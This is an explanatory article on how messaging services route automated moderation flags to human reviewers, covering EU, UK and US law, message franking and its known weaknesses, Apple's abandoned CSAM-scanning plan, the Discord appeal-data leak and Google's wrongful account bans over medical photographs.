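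Under Article 20, online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' content to the public, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. They may use software to help with complaints, but qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". This is the clearest right to a human appeal in any of the laws described here. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, which charges them little or nothing. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the body's decision does not bind it. Small companies are generally exempt from both articles.

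These rules usually do not cover private messages. The DSA's explanatory text excludes private messaging from the definition of an online platform because a private message goes to a finite number of people whom the sender has chosen. It also gives interpersonal communication services as an example of a "mere conduit", a service that only transmits information. Article 17 covers hosting, so it probably does not apply to an ordinary chat app either. This is less certain for a service that keeps years of conversations on its servers, because storage defines a host.

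The DSA's platform duties can apply to public channels and groups that anyone can join automatically, because their posts are available to a potentially unlimited audience. The duties generally don't apply if an administrator has to approve each new member. In January 2026 the European Commission designated WhatsApp as a very large online platform because of Channels, its public broadcast feature, but excluded its private messaging. A WhatsApp user can therefore demand a human decision on a complaint about a deleted channel post but cannot rely on the DSA to challenge a blocked private message.

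The law is harder to apply to mixed services such as Instagram, an online platform that also carries direct messages. If Meta closes an entire Instagram account because of a picture in a private chat, the user also loses their public posts. The wording of Article 20 of the DSA covers account suspensions regardless of which part of the service the picture came from, so the user has a good argument for an appeal. Meta could reply that the decision concerned a messaging service, which the platform rules exclude. A cautious company would allow the appeal anyway, since it already has the staff and procedure to handle appeals about public posts.

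Some more general duties apply even to services that only transmit messages. These services must explain any content moderation in their terms, including the use of algorithms and human review, and must take users' rights into account when they apply restrictions. Larger services must also publish yearly reports that include error rates for automated moderation.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

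Article 22 of the GDPR can fill part of this gap, because it applies whether or not a message was public. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the user can still demand a human review, state their case and contest the decision.

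Losing an account can affect a person significantly, depending on what they used it for, while a blurred picture is unlikely to. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against X, formerly Twitter, whose software had restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, after he posted about the EU's proposal against child abuse material. The court found the restriction significant enough for Article 22, partly because he used the account for his work. The ruling came from a national court of first instance and concerned a public platform, so it does not settle how other courts would treat a private messaging account. But someone who runs a small business through a chat app could make much the same argument.

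Companies cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities have long advised that the person must have the competence and authority to change the decision and must actually consider the relevant data. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. By analogy, a classifier's score might count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it without properly examining the message.

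This may be a problem for automatic reports of known CSAM. The interim regulation allows them without human confirmation but leaves the GDPR in force, and a report to the police is hard to call insignificant. A service could argue that the report decides nothing, since officers investigate before they act, or that the regulation itself authorises the practice. Neither argument is certain to succeed. Having a reviewer look briefly at the material before it is reported removes most of the risk.

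The Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new wording would turn the right into a list of cases in which companies may make automated decisions. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would help services that suspend accounts automatically and argue that they must do so to enforce their terms. The proposal would keep the right to human intervention afterwards, so it would mainly affect the first decision, not the appeal.

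### The United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers private messages on apps such as WhatsApp, but exempts email, text messages and one-to-one live voice calls. Section 21 requires every service the Act covers to run a complaints procedure that is easy to find and use, including for children. Users can complain if a service takes down their content, or warns, suspends or bans them, because it considers the content illegal. They can also complain if detection software led to a restriction and they believe the service used the software in a way its terms of service did not describe.

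Users have weaker rights when a company acts on a violation of its own rules rather than on illegal content. The main complaint right covers only action against illegal content, so it doesn't apply when an app bans a user for legal but unwelcome messages. The Act places broader duties on the largest services, but the government's thresholds for that category require a recommender system (software that selects content for users), which a simple messaging app may not have. The Act also imposes no general duty to tell people about a restriction and the reasons for it, so a sender who has the right to complain about a message's removal may never learn that it was removed.

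Ofcom, the communications regulator, sets out the details in codes of practice. A service that follows the codes counts as complying with the corresponding duties. The codes recommend that services acknowledge complaints and tell users roughly when to expect a decision. Large services, and those with several serious risks, should set targets for the speed and accuracy of appeals. The codes don't require a person to decide each appeal. If an appeal succeeds, the service should restore the content or account as far as possible and take steps to stop its software from removing the same content again.

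The Online Safety Act forbids Ofcom from using its codes to recommend software that analyses privately communicated content. Ofcom's recommendation to use hash matching for CSAM therefore covers only public content, as does its advice to have people review a suitable share of the matches. Whether content is private depends on how many people can access it, what restrictions there are on access and how easily users can share it further, so a large group chat may count as public. Ofcom can separately order a service to use accredited technology against CSAM in private messages, but only by giving that service a formal notice.

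A right to human intervention comes from data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that permit more automated decisions but require safeguards for significant ones. The company must inform the person, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the decision. A decision counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", so it may still count as solely automated if a reviewer merely clicked through a queue.

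### The United States

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires American providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible once they have actual knowledge of it. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, and increased how long providers must preserve reported material from 90 days to a year. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined $850,000 for a first violation. The statute does not require providers to search for such material or to have an employee look at a file before reporting it.

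Users in the United States have no general right of appeal, so someone who loses a messaging account usually has only the procedure the company chooses to offer. Federal law has no equivalent of the DSA's complaint procedure, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies from many lawsuits over their moderation decisions. Another federal provision limits their liability for reports to NCMEC, except in cases such as intentional misconduct or recklessness. Texas passed a law in 2021 that requires large social media platforms to notify users of removals and hear appeals, but the Supreme Court sent a challenge to it back to the lower courts in 2024.

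In the United States, human review can affect whether police need a warrant. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company opens a file and passes it on, the police can usually look at it without a warrant, because the company's search has already ended the owner's privacy in it. They may not search further than the company did. Courts disagree about how this rule applies when only software has examined the file.

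In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments with images that Google employees had previously classified as child abuse. Google reported the files without anyone at the company opening them. A police officer opened them without a warrant and described the pictures in an application to search Wilson's email account and home. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that the officer had gone beyond Google's search because opening the files revealed exactly what they showed, while Google's report had only put them in a general category. The court overturned Wilson's federal conviction. A California state court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same search and upheld his separate state conviction.

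In *United States v. Maher* (2024), Google had again reported a hash match without having anyone open the file, and an investigator had looked at it without a warrant. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, agreed with the Ninth Circuit that the match did not justify the warrantless search. But it allowed the evidence because the police had reasonably relied on the law at the time, and it upheld Maher's conviction.

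Two other federal appeals courts had accepted warrantless viewing. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit reasoned that a detective who opened matched files had merely confirmed what the hash already indicated. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that a match made the file's contents virtually certain. Miller had not contested the reliability of Google's matching, so the court did not have to examine how a wrong image might get onto a list. The courts disagree partly about evidence and partly about privacy. The Ninth Circuit's point that seeing a picture reveals more than knowing its category would still apply if matching were perfect.

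The practical lesson for a service is to record whether an employee opened the exact file in the report, because the Ninth Circuit did not accept a review of another copy years earlier as enough. A match on one attachment also does not justify opening everything else in the message. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter had matched one of four images in an email, but NCMEC opened all four. The Tenth Circuit treated NCMEC as a government body for this purpose and found that it had carried out a search.

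If nobody has opened the file, the police can still apply for a warrant based on the match, but that takes time, which matters if a child is in danger. Congress could not easily fix this by ordering companies to search their users' messages, because courts might then treat the companies as government agents and require warrants for those searches. A company that reviews flags for its own reasons avoids much of this difficulty.

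### The rules side by side

| Jurisdiction and law | Human check | Notice | Appeal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: interim regulation, private unencrypted messages | Before a report of new CSAM or grooming; general oversight otherwise | After removal, blocking or suspension | Complaint to the service, supervisory authority or court | Known CSAM needs no prior confirmation; a report alone triggers no individual notice |
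| EU: Digital Services Act, mainly public channels | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints | Statement of reasons, including any use of automation | Internal complaint, then an outside body | Ordinary private messaging is largely excluded |
| EU: GDPR, significant automated decisions | On request, where the company relies on a contract or consent | General information about automated decisions | Right to contest the decision | Courts have not settled which actions on private messages are significant |
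| UK: Online Safety Act and data protection law | On request for significant automated decisions; not required for every appeal | No general duty under the Online Safety Act; data protection law covers significant automated decisions | Complaint to the service about action against allegedly illegal content | Weaker rights when a service enforces its own rules |
| US: federal law | None required, but it affects whether police need a warrant | No general duty | No general right | Users depend on the company's own procedure |

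## Getting a flagged message to a reviewer

A reviewer can judge a flag only if they can see the message. If a service stores readable messages on its servers, the company mainly has to decide which employees may see them and how much they may see. If the messages are end-to-end encrypted, the company can't show a reviewer a message until someone in the conversation shares it. If a filter on the sender's phone blocks a message before it is sent, the only copy may be on that phone.

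### Where the service can read the messages

Two workplace chat apps, Slack and Zulip, strictly limit what reviewers see. On Slack, an organisation's owners choose who reviews flagged content. A reviewer without access to the private channel sees the flagged message, who flagged it and why, but not the rest of the conversation. Zulip's *Report a message* applies the same limit to direct messages, so moderators see only the ones a user reported. Both companies chose this limit for privacy, since their servers can read messages and could have shown reviewers more. Users can supply some of the missing context themselves, and Zulip requires a description when the reason given for a report is "other".

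A reviewer often needs to see more than the flagged message to judge it. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) gives an example in which Alice sends Bob two messages, the second about a loss. Bob's reply looks like mockery of the loss unless the reviewer can see that he was answering her first message.

A reasonable compromise is to start with little and let the reviewer open more for a recorded reason. Suppose the example service, which is invented, showed reviewers ten messages before and ten after every flagged one. Its 5,450 daily flags would expose about 114,000 private messages a day. If reviewers saw only the flagged message at first and needed the other twenty in one case out of five, the total would be about 27,000. The right starting point depends on the suspected violation:

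| Suspected violation | What the reviewer sees first | What they can open for a recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known abuse image | The image | Usually nothing |
| New abuse image | The image | Nearby messages, if it could be a medical or family photograph |
| Threat or harassment | The message and a few on either side | Earlier messages between the same people |
| Grooming | The passages that the software flagged, in order | The rest of the exchange |
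| Phishing | The link and the text around it | Other messages in which the sender used the link |

Only the reviewer assigned to a case should be able to open it, and only until they decide it. Reviewers don't need to search for accounts by name, and an employee who can do so could read an ex-partner's messages. This is much harder if the system assigns the cases. The service can also hide names and profile pictures unless they matter to the decision, and keep intimate pictures away from staff who only check phishing links.

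The service should log who opened which messages and files, when they opened them, and why they asked for more context. In the United States, this log is also the record that matters for police warrants. Somebody outside the review team should check samples of the log for odd patterns, such as a reviewer who opens whole conversations far more often than colleagues. The log shouldn't contain the messages themselves, or it becomes a second archive of private conversations.

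If the reviewer rejects the flag, the service should immediately delete the review copy and leave the original in the chat. If the service acts on the flag, it should keep what the reviewer saw so that an appeal can use the same evidence, subject to limits such as the EU's 12 months for suspected abuse material. People easily forget copies in backups, screenshots and a contractor's ticketing system. The service can avoid many of these by having reviewers work inside its own system without being able to download anything.

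### What a report from an encrypted chat contains

On an encrypted service, a recipient's report takes the place of the program's flag. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023) explains that encrypted services rely more heavily on their users to find abuse. As the title suggests, these users worry that a report can also expose their own messages.

In September 2021, the news organisation ProPublica described how more than 1,000 contract workers in Austin, Dublin and Singapore reviewed content reported on WhatsApp. When a user reported a message, reviewers received it and the four before it, including any pictures and videos. Some readers concluded that WhatsApp could read everybody's chats. ProPublica then reworded the article to clarify that the company examined only conversations that users had reported and did not break the encryption.

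WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone* describes what WhatsApp receives a little differently, as the last five messages that the reported person or group sent to the user, along with the ID of that person or group and the messages' time and type. WhatsApp does not notify the person reported. On this description, the reviewer doesn't see what the reporting user wrote. That protects the user's privacy, but the reviewer can't tell whether an insult was a reply to a worse one. A sender might also keep a threat out of the report by following it with five harmless messages, unless the user can select the threat.

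When a user reports an encrypted conversation on Messenger, "recent messages" from it go to Meta for review, according to Meta's help page *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*. These may include the user's own messages. The page does not specify who reads the reports. In *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023), Meta promises that nobody, including Meta, can see what people send unless a user reports it. Meta's *The Labyrinth Encrypted Message Storage Protocol* (2026) makes the same exception for messages that a user explicitly shares, but warns readers not to treat the paper as an assurance about Meta's products.

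Texas disputes such promises in a lawsuit over WhatsApp. According to Security Boulevard's *Conflicting Messages on Messages* (2026), the state argues that users took WhatsApp's statements to mean that the company could not read their messages at all. These claims are still allegations. The important question is whether staff can read ordinary messages without any user taking action. Bloomberg has reported that two contract moderators described broad access to WhatsApp messages. If they saw those messages in the user-report queue, their account is compatible with working encryption.

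Recipients' reports also leave large gaps. Two adults who willingly exchange abuse images won't report each other, and a child who trusts a groomer may not report anything until it is too late. An encrypted service can give a reviewer good evidence about harassment and fraud, because the recipient usually wants help, but much less about crimes that both participants hide.

### How message franking shows that a report is genuine

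A recipient could also invent a message and report it to get somebody else banned. An ordinary service can check the report against its own copy of the messages, but an encrypted service has no copy it can read. Facebook developed message franking, named after the stamp a post office puts on a letter, to stop one user from forging a report that incriminates another, according to a Facebook talk listed in the Oxford Mathematical Institute's *Seminar series*.

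Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016) sets out the method, which uses a function called HMAC. HMAC turns a key and a text into a short code, or tag. If either the key or the text changes, so does the tag, and nobody can work out the text from the tag. The whole procedure needs two tags:

sender's tag = HMAC(random number, message)

server's tag = HMAC(server's secret key, sender's tag + sender + recipient + time)

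1. Alice's phone generates a random number and uses it to calculate the first tag. This tag commits her to the text, because she can't later find another text that produces the same tag. The phone encrypts the message and the random number together, and sends them with the tag.
2. Facebook's server cannot read the message, but it can see the sender's tag. It combines that tag with the names of sender and recipient and the time, calculates its own tag with a key that only Facebook has, and passes everything on to Bob.
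3. Bob's phone decrypts the message, finds the random number and recalculates the sender's tag. If the result is different, the phone discards the message without showing it, so Alice can't send Bob a text message that he would be unable to report. Otherwise it stores the message with both tags.
4. If Bob reports the message, his phone sends Facebook the text, the random number, the server's tag and the details of sender, recipient and time.
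5. Facebook recalculates the first tag from the text and the random number, and then the second from the first. If the result matches the server's tag that Bob submitted, the report is genuine.

Suppose Bob changes "see you tomorrow" to "I'll hurt you tomorrow" before he reports it. Changing the text changes the sender's tag, which changes the server's tag. Bob can't calculate the new server's tag because he doesn't have Facebook's key.

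A successful check proves that Alice's device sent the text to Bob and that it passed through Facebook's server at the recorded time. It doesn't prove that Alice was holding the phone, or that the message breaks a rule. It also proves nothing to outsiders, because only Facebook can check the tag and, since it has the key, it could also produce a false one. Facebook intended this limit so that if someone leaks a reported message, nobody outside the company can use the tag to prove that Alice wrote it. A court would have to rely on Facebook's word or on other evidence, such as Alice's phone.

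Franking doesn't weaken the encryption of messages that nobody reports. *Outside Looking In* (2022) points out that the recipient of a reported message could always read it and has chosen to show it to someone. It also notes that franking can protect a person who reports CSAM by showing that they received the picture and did not send it. But not every encrypted service uses franking, and some newer variants could weaken the guarantee of a private conversation.

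### Messages missing from a report

Ordinary franking checks each message separately, so Bob can leave the message in which he provoked Alice out of his report without the moderator noticing. Timestamps don't fully establish the order of messages either, because Bob may have written his reply before Alice's last message reached him. Reports can also reveal too much. *SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation methods for encrypted services, describes schemes in which reporting one message discloses a whole session, and later schemes that let the victim choose which part to reveal.

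Namavari and Ristenpart propose a way to let users choose which messages to report while showing the reviewer where messages are missing. In a chat between two people, the server counts the messages each person has sent and received, and adds the current counts to each message's tag as it passes through. If Alice reports Bob's fourth and sixth messages, the counts show that she left out the fifth. She can also include the fifth with its text hidden, so that the reviewer sees where it belongs but cannot read it. A reviewer who considers the gap important can ask Alice for the missing message.

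The method also lets Alice report her own messages, which a reviewer may need for context, but only if Bob's phone has confirmed that each one arrived properly. A manipulated phone could withhold these confirmations. Alice's app would detect this and could end the conversation, but she could not prove to a moderator that Bob's phone had withheld them. The server must also keep counters for every conversation, which may be too much work for a very large service. Namavari and Ristenpart describe a version that stores the counts on users' phones and relies on honest users to report attempts to reuse old ones. They prove mathematically that their designs are secure, but leave open how to show moderators the order of messages clearly.

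### The picture that reviewers could not see

*Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2018) showed that a sender could deliver an abusive picture on Messenger and keep it out of any report. The weakness was in attachments, which Messenger encrypted with a faster method, AES-GCM, and stored on Facebook's server. For each attachment, Messenger franked only a short message containing the file's identifier, its decryption key and a hash of the encrypted file.

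An attacker can construct an AES-GCM encrypted file that opens as one picture with one key and as a different picture with another. The researchers built a file that showed either a kitten or a salamander, with the salamander standing in for the abusive picture. They took about three hours on an ordinary processor to find a suitable starting value, and they could reuse the value for other pictures.

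The attacker uploaded this file once and sent the victim two messages about it, first with the key for the kitten and then with the key for the salamander. The victim saw both pictures. When the victim reported the conversation, Facebook's software correctly verified both messages but treated the second as a duplicate because they had the same file identifier. The report therefore contained only the kitten, and the reviewer would not have known about the other picture.

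Facebook changed its server software so that it no longer dropped the second picture, and paid the researchers a reward. This was quicker than updating the app on every phone. Dodis and colleagues call the repair ad hoc, because the encryption still allowed one file to decrypt to two different pictures, and a later software change could bring the problem back. They recommend an encryption method that ties each file to a single picture, and designed a fast one. Other services should test the whole path to the reviewer's screen, because Facebook's franking of the short messages worked but the program that assembled the report still lost the evidence.

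### Letting the sender submit a message that the phone blocked

An on-device filter creates a different problem, because the sender wants the review and the recipient has never seen the message. The parental notifications that Apple dropped from Communication Safety would have let a parent look at the picture on the child's phone and notice a mistake, as Apple (2021) pointed out. That doesn't help an adult whose own phone refuses to send a message.

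Such a sender could submit the message to the service. The following design is a proposal. When the filter blocks a message, the phone calculates a tag from the text and a random number, as in franking. It then creates a short record with the tag, the rule, the filter version, the verdict and the time, and signs it with a key in the phone's security chip. The record stays on the phone and does not contain the text.

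The phone shows the sender a notice that it has blocked the message and offers a review. Before anything leaves the phone, the sender sees exactly what the reviewer will see. If the sender agrees, the phone sends the message, the random number and the signed record to the review team over an encrypted connection. The service checks the signature, recalculates the tag and runs the same version of the filter again. If a reviewer then finds that the filter was wrong, the service returns a signed permission for that one message, and the phone sends the message.

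The service could do without the signature if it kept every version of the filter and used them to test the submitted message. But the signed record also lets the service reject messages that no filter blocked, which would otherwise waste reviewers' time, and gives the sender evidence if the company later denies that the block happened. That evidence is imperfect because somebody who takes control of the phone may be able to make the filter sign a false verdict.

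Submitting a flagged message reveals the message, the sender's account and the filter's decision to the company. The reviewer usually doesn't need to know the intended recipient, so the phone can leave that out. A sender who adds earlier messages for context also discloses the other person's words without asking them, so the screen should warn the sender. Even records that nobody submits can do harm, because a jealous partner or a border guard who unlocks the phone could find a list of flagged messages, so the phone should delete the records after a few days.

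People could also abuse the review. A spammer could submit slightly different versions of a message to learn which ones a person will approve, and anyone could flood the queue or send reviewers shocking pictures. A daily limit for each account would reduce all three problems. Coercion is harder to prevent, because an employer or an official could order someone to submit a blocked message. The company could also make submission a condition for keeping the account, or switch it on by default. That would turn the review into the kind of scanning that critics of on-device filters fear, with little change to the software. Users should be able to decide each time whether to submit a message, with no penalty for declining.

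### Why nobody should have to resend suspected abuse images

This submission button must not appear when the filter suspects CSAM. Sending such an image can be a crime even if the sender only wants to report a mistake, and every transmission creates another copy. According to Apple, NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally possess the material. A user may be right that a family photograph is harmless, but a company should not ask them to risk prosecution by submitting it for review.

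The service usually doesn't need another copy of a flagged picture for review. If it scans messages on its server, it can show the reviewer the copy it stored after the flag. In Facebook's system for encrypted attachments, the server had the encrypted file, so a recipient's report only needed to include the key to decrypt it. Franking recorded who had sent the picture.

If an on-device filter blocked the picture before it left the phone, the service has no copy. The sender could still submit the signed record and a written explanation without the image, but a reviewer can't correct the individual decision from those alone. If many people complain about the same version of the filter, staff can test it on lawful pictures and withdraw it if necessary. A real drawback of this rule is that a parent whose photograph for the doctor is blocked would still have to take the child to the surgery.

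### Apple's plan to review accounts only after 30 matches

In August 2021 Apple announced a way to find known CSAM among photos that people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Although the plan did not cover messages, it shows how a company can use encryption to restrict what its own reviewers see. Apple postponed the plan a month later and abandoned it in December 2022.

The phone would have calculated a fingerprint of each photograph being uploaded to iCloud and compared it with an encrypted list of fingerprints of known abuse images. The phone could not have decrypted the result, so its owner could not have seen whether a photograph matched. The phone would have attached the encrypted result and a small version of the photograph to the upload. Apple's servers could have decrypted only the matching results, and only after an account had passed a threshold, initially 30 matches.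 Phones would also have sent some fake results so that Apple could not count the matches in accounts below the threshold.

A second, independent fingerprint then had to confirm the matches before reviewers saw the small pictures. If the reviewers agreed that these were CSAM, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC. They had no originals for comparison and judged only the small pictures. A reviewer could therefore have rejected a harmless picture that somebody had added to the list.

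Apple tested the fingerprints on 100 million photographs that were not CSAM and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million and set the threshold so that fewer than one account in a trillion would pass it by mistake. At that rate, even a library of five million photographs would have about five false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be roughly three in 100 trillion. But this calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Thirty nearly identical shots of the same scene could all match, which is one reason to have a person look before the account is closed.

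The drawback of the threshold is that staff would never have seen an account with ten known abuse images. The threshold would suit private messages even less, since a single new picture may be the only sign that a child is in danger.

Critics objected mainly to the scanning itself. According to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021), security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that governments could use it for mass surveillance. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reported that Apple then published the threshold and promised to use only fingerprints that organisations in more than one country had supplied. Apple also argued that a government would have to corrupt both the list and the human reviewers to misuse the system, and promised to refuse any such demand.

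Critics answer that these safeguards depend on Apple's continued good behaviour. The technology blog Educated Guesswork noted that nothing in the system prevented Apple from scanning photographs that never left the phone, and that Apple had merely chosen not to. This seems right, because the encryption limited what a reviewer could open under Apple's rules but could not stop Apple from changing those rules in a later version of the software.

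### The identity documents that leaked from Discord's appeals

The evidence users supply for an appeal can be more sensitive than the flagged message. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had stolen data about people who had contacted its customer support or safety teams. Discord told The Record that the hackers might have obtained photos of government IDs from about 70,000 users, which a contractor had used to review appeals about users' ages. The stolen data also included names, email addresses, IP addresses and credit card information, according to PC Gamer's *Discord says 70,000 age-verification ID photos may have been leaked*.

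The true number is disputed. Cyber Daily quoted the malware research group vx-underground, which put it at 2,185,151 photographs. The hackers claimed to have data on 5.5 million users, according to the email company Proton. Discord called the hackers' numbers incorrect and part of an extortion attempt. Counting photographs instead of people could explain part of the difference, but two million photographs from 70,000 users would be about 31 each, implausibly many for an age check. Discord's figure is its own estimate, and the larger ones come from outsiders or people who wanted money, so 70,000 is best treated as the number Discord has admitted.

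It is also unclear who was responsible. Discord blamed its support contractor, 5CA, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). According to Proton, 5CA denied that it had handled identity documents for Discord or that its systems had been hacked, but conceded that human error might have played a part.

An appeal about a flagged message rarely requires an identity document such as a passport. Logging in already shows that the user controls the account, and the reviewer has to decide what the message meant. Suspended users should therefore keep enough access to log in and appeal. If a user has lost access to the account or the dispute is about their age, an employee may have to check a document. The service can then record the result and delete the image. It should keep such images out of the general support system, where many people and programs have access to old tickets.

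The storage period largely determines how much a thief can take. For example, if a service received 100 identity documents a day, it would hold 36,500 under a one-year limit but 700 under a seven-day limit. Discord later tested an age check that could store the information for up to seven days, according to Fortune. But it also planned to ask more people for evidence. *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) describes a system that estimates ages automatically. If it cannot confirm that users are adults, and they want to avoid the restrictions for teenagers, it asks them for a face scan or an identity document. Adults whom the software misjudges then have to hand over new personal data to correct the company's mistake.

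## Carrying out the first review

Once a reviewer can open a flagged message, the service must decide who reads it, what they compare it with and what happens to the user in the meantime. In a hypothetical case, Marta sends her sister a message in Portuguese that means "If you leave me, I'll burn the house down with you in it." A classifier gives it a high score for threats. A minute later Marta writes, "He sent me this last night. What should I do?" She has copied a threat her husband made against her.

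### From the queue to a decision

Until a person decides, the service should take only steps it can reverse. It holds Marta's message and leaves her account open. Its records should list the message as undecided. Otherwise, another program may count it as a violation, for example under a rule that suspends anyone after three violations. Even holding the message does some harm, because the sister receives Marta's question without the threat it refers to.

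The system then assigns the flag by language and specialism. A Portuguese speaker can notice slang or a change of speaker that a machine translation loses, and a reviewer who handles threats every day knows that victims forward threats they have received. If nobody on duty reads the language, the service should find someone who does or release the message. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, notes that overworked moderators may concentrate on some types of content and become less sensitive to others, so a specialist in threats who sees signs of grooming should be able to pass the case to a colleague.

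The reviewer starts with the minimum context that might be enough for a decision. For a threat, this includes a few messages before and after the flagged one, so the reviewer can already see Marta's question.

Next, the reviewer compares the message with a written rule, such as "Users may not state an intention to cause serious harm to a person. They may quote someone else's threat in order to report it or ask for help." Marta's message describes serious harm, but the intention is her husband's, so the exception applies and the reviewer dismisses the flag.

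Reviewers also need to be able to answer "can't tell". *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) re-checked 500 labels that expert raters had given to online comments. For hate speech, the new label matched the experts' in 90% of cases and differed in 2%, while the other 8% lacked the context needed to judge. A reviewer who can't tell should open more context or pass the case to a senior colleague. If the colleague can't tell either, the service should not punish the user.

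Before the service closes an account or reports a user, a second reviewer should read the message without seeing the first decision or the reasons for it. Someone who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the flag may simply agree. If the two reviewers disagree, a senior reviewer decides. Marta's case doesn't need a second reader, since nothing will happen to her account. But the service should have someone recheck a sample of dismissed flags in the most serious categories, because a wrong dismissal can leave a child in contact with an abuser.

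Marta broke no rule, but somebody may be about to hurt her, so the reviewer escalates the case to a safety specialist. The specialist can send her details of local help and, if the danger seems immediate and the law allows it, contact the emergency services. Reviewers should also escalate a case when the rule is unclear, the law is in doubt, or they know someone involved.

The reviewer then records which clause they applied, which words they based the decision on and what extra context they opened. For Marta's message, "Quoted threat; the next message attributes it to someone else" is enough. The reviewer needs to record a reason for dismissing a flag as well as for confirming one, or the service can't find out why its filter keeps flagging victims.

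Finally, the decision has a deadline. This table suggests time limits and what should happen when reviewers miss them:

| Case | Time limit | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|
| A child may be in danger now | 15 minutes, day and night | The system alerts a supervisor and keeps the restriction |
| Suspected new abuse image | 4 hours | A supervisor takes over and the image stays on hold |
| Other held message | 1 hour | The service releases the message |
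| Provisional suspension | 24 hours | The service restores the account, unless the flag is a match with a verified fingerprint |

### How Google's reviewers repeated the software's mistake

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and took photographs with his Android phone to track the problem. His wife arranged a video consultation for the next morning, and a nurse asked for pictures in advance. She texted some close-ups from his phone to hers and uploaded them to the health provider's messaging system. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), which made the case public, identifies the father only as Mark.

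Mark's phone also backed up the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier for detecting new abuse images flagged them. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account for "harmful content". He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, and because Google was his phone company, he lost his phone number too. Without his number and email address, he couldn't receive security codes for other accounts. He asked for a review and explained the infection. A few days later, Google refused to restore the account and gave no further explanation.

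Google's staff had looked at the pictures, and Claire Lilley, the company's head of child safety operations, told the newspaper that reviewers had not detected a rash or redness. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would understand conditions that might appear in medical photographs. Staff then reviewed the rest of the account and found a video from six months earlier that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Google also considered problematic. Mark didn't remember the video and could no longer open it, but he thought it sounded like a private family moment one morning.

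Google reported the case, and within a week of the photographs the San Francisco police had served search warrants for everything in Mark's account, including his messages, internet searches and location history. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He tried to tell Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December. He sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account.

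The same thing happened a day later to Cassio, a father in Houston who had photographed his son at a paediatrician's request and sent the pictures to his wife through Google's chat service. A detective cleared him after reading his exchange with the paediatrician. A Google support agent later told him that sending the pictures to his wife had broken the chat service's terms.

Kashmir Hill, the reporter on the story, later said that neither man ever recovered his account, but that one got back some data that had gone to the police. Pixel Envy's blog post *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports her answer.

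The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) blames Google's employees as well as its software. The reviewers seem to have looked for signs of illness in the picture, but a swelling that worries a parent may not be obvious to a stranger. Cassio was cleared by his correspondence with the doctor, which the picture could not show. A second reviewer with only the same photograph might well have made the same mistake.

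More material didn't help in Mark's case either. Staff searched his account and became suspicious of a family video too, perhaps because they already suspected abuse. They needed to know whether the photographs were for a doctor. In Cassio's case, the messages around the pictures may have shown this. Mark's exchange with the health provider was on another company's system, so Google would have had to ask him. Asking before making a report could warn a real abuser, but Mark already knew about the suspicion once Google had disabled his account, and his explanation arrived within days.

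Google now promises that people will review all newly identified CSAM before it acts, and that it will keep updating its approach to consider context. It may also warn the user or restrict some products instead of disabling the whole account. Google doesn't mention a second reader or a time limit for the first review in its public description.

Context helps only if the rules let reviewers take it into account. A later New York Times report, carried by the NZ Herald, described Jennifer Watkins, an Australian mother whose seven-year-old son had uploaded a video of his bottom to YouTube on a dare. An employee confirmed the flag, and Watkins lost access to all her Google accounts. She explained what had happened, but support agents replied that even a child's oblivious act broke the rules. Google restored her account a day after a reporter asked about it. Dave Willner, who has worked on safety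 at several technology companies, pointed out in the same report that paedophiles also collect innocent pictures. That is a reason to remove the video, but hardly a reason to take away the mother's email. Reviewers should therefore decide separately whether the content may stay and what should happen to the account.

### Deference to the machine's judgement

People who check a program's output tend to rely on it too much and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. So the layout of the reviewer's screen can reduce or increase the bias.

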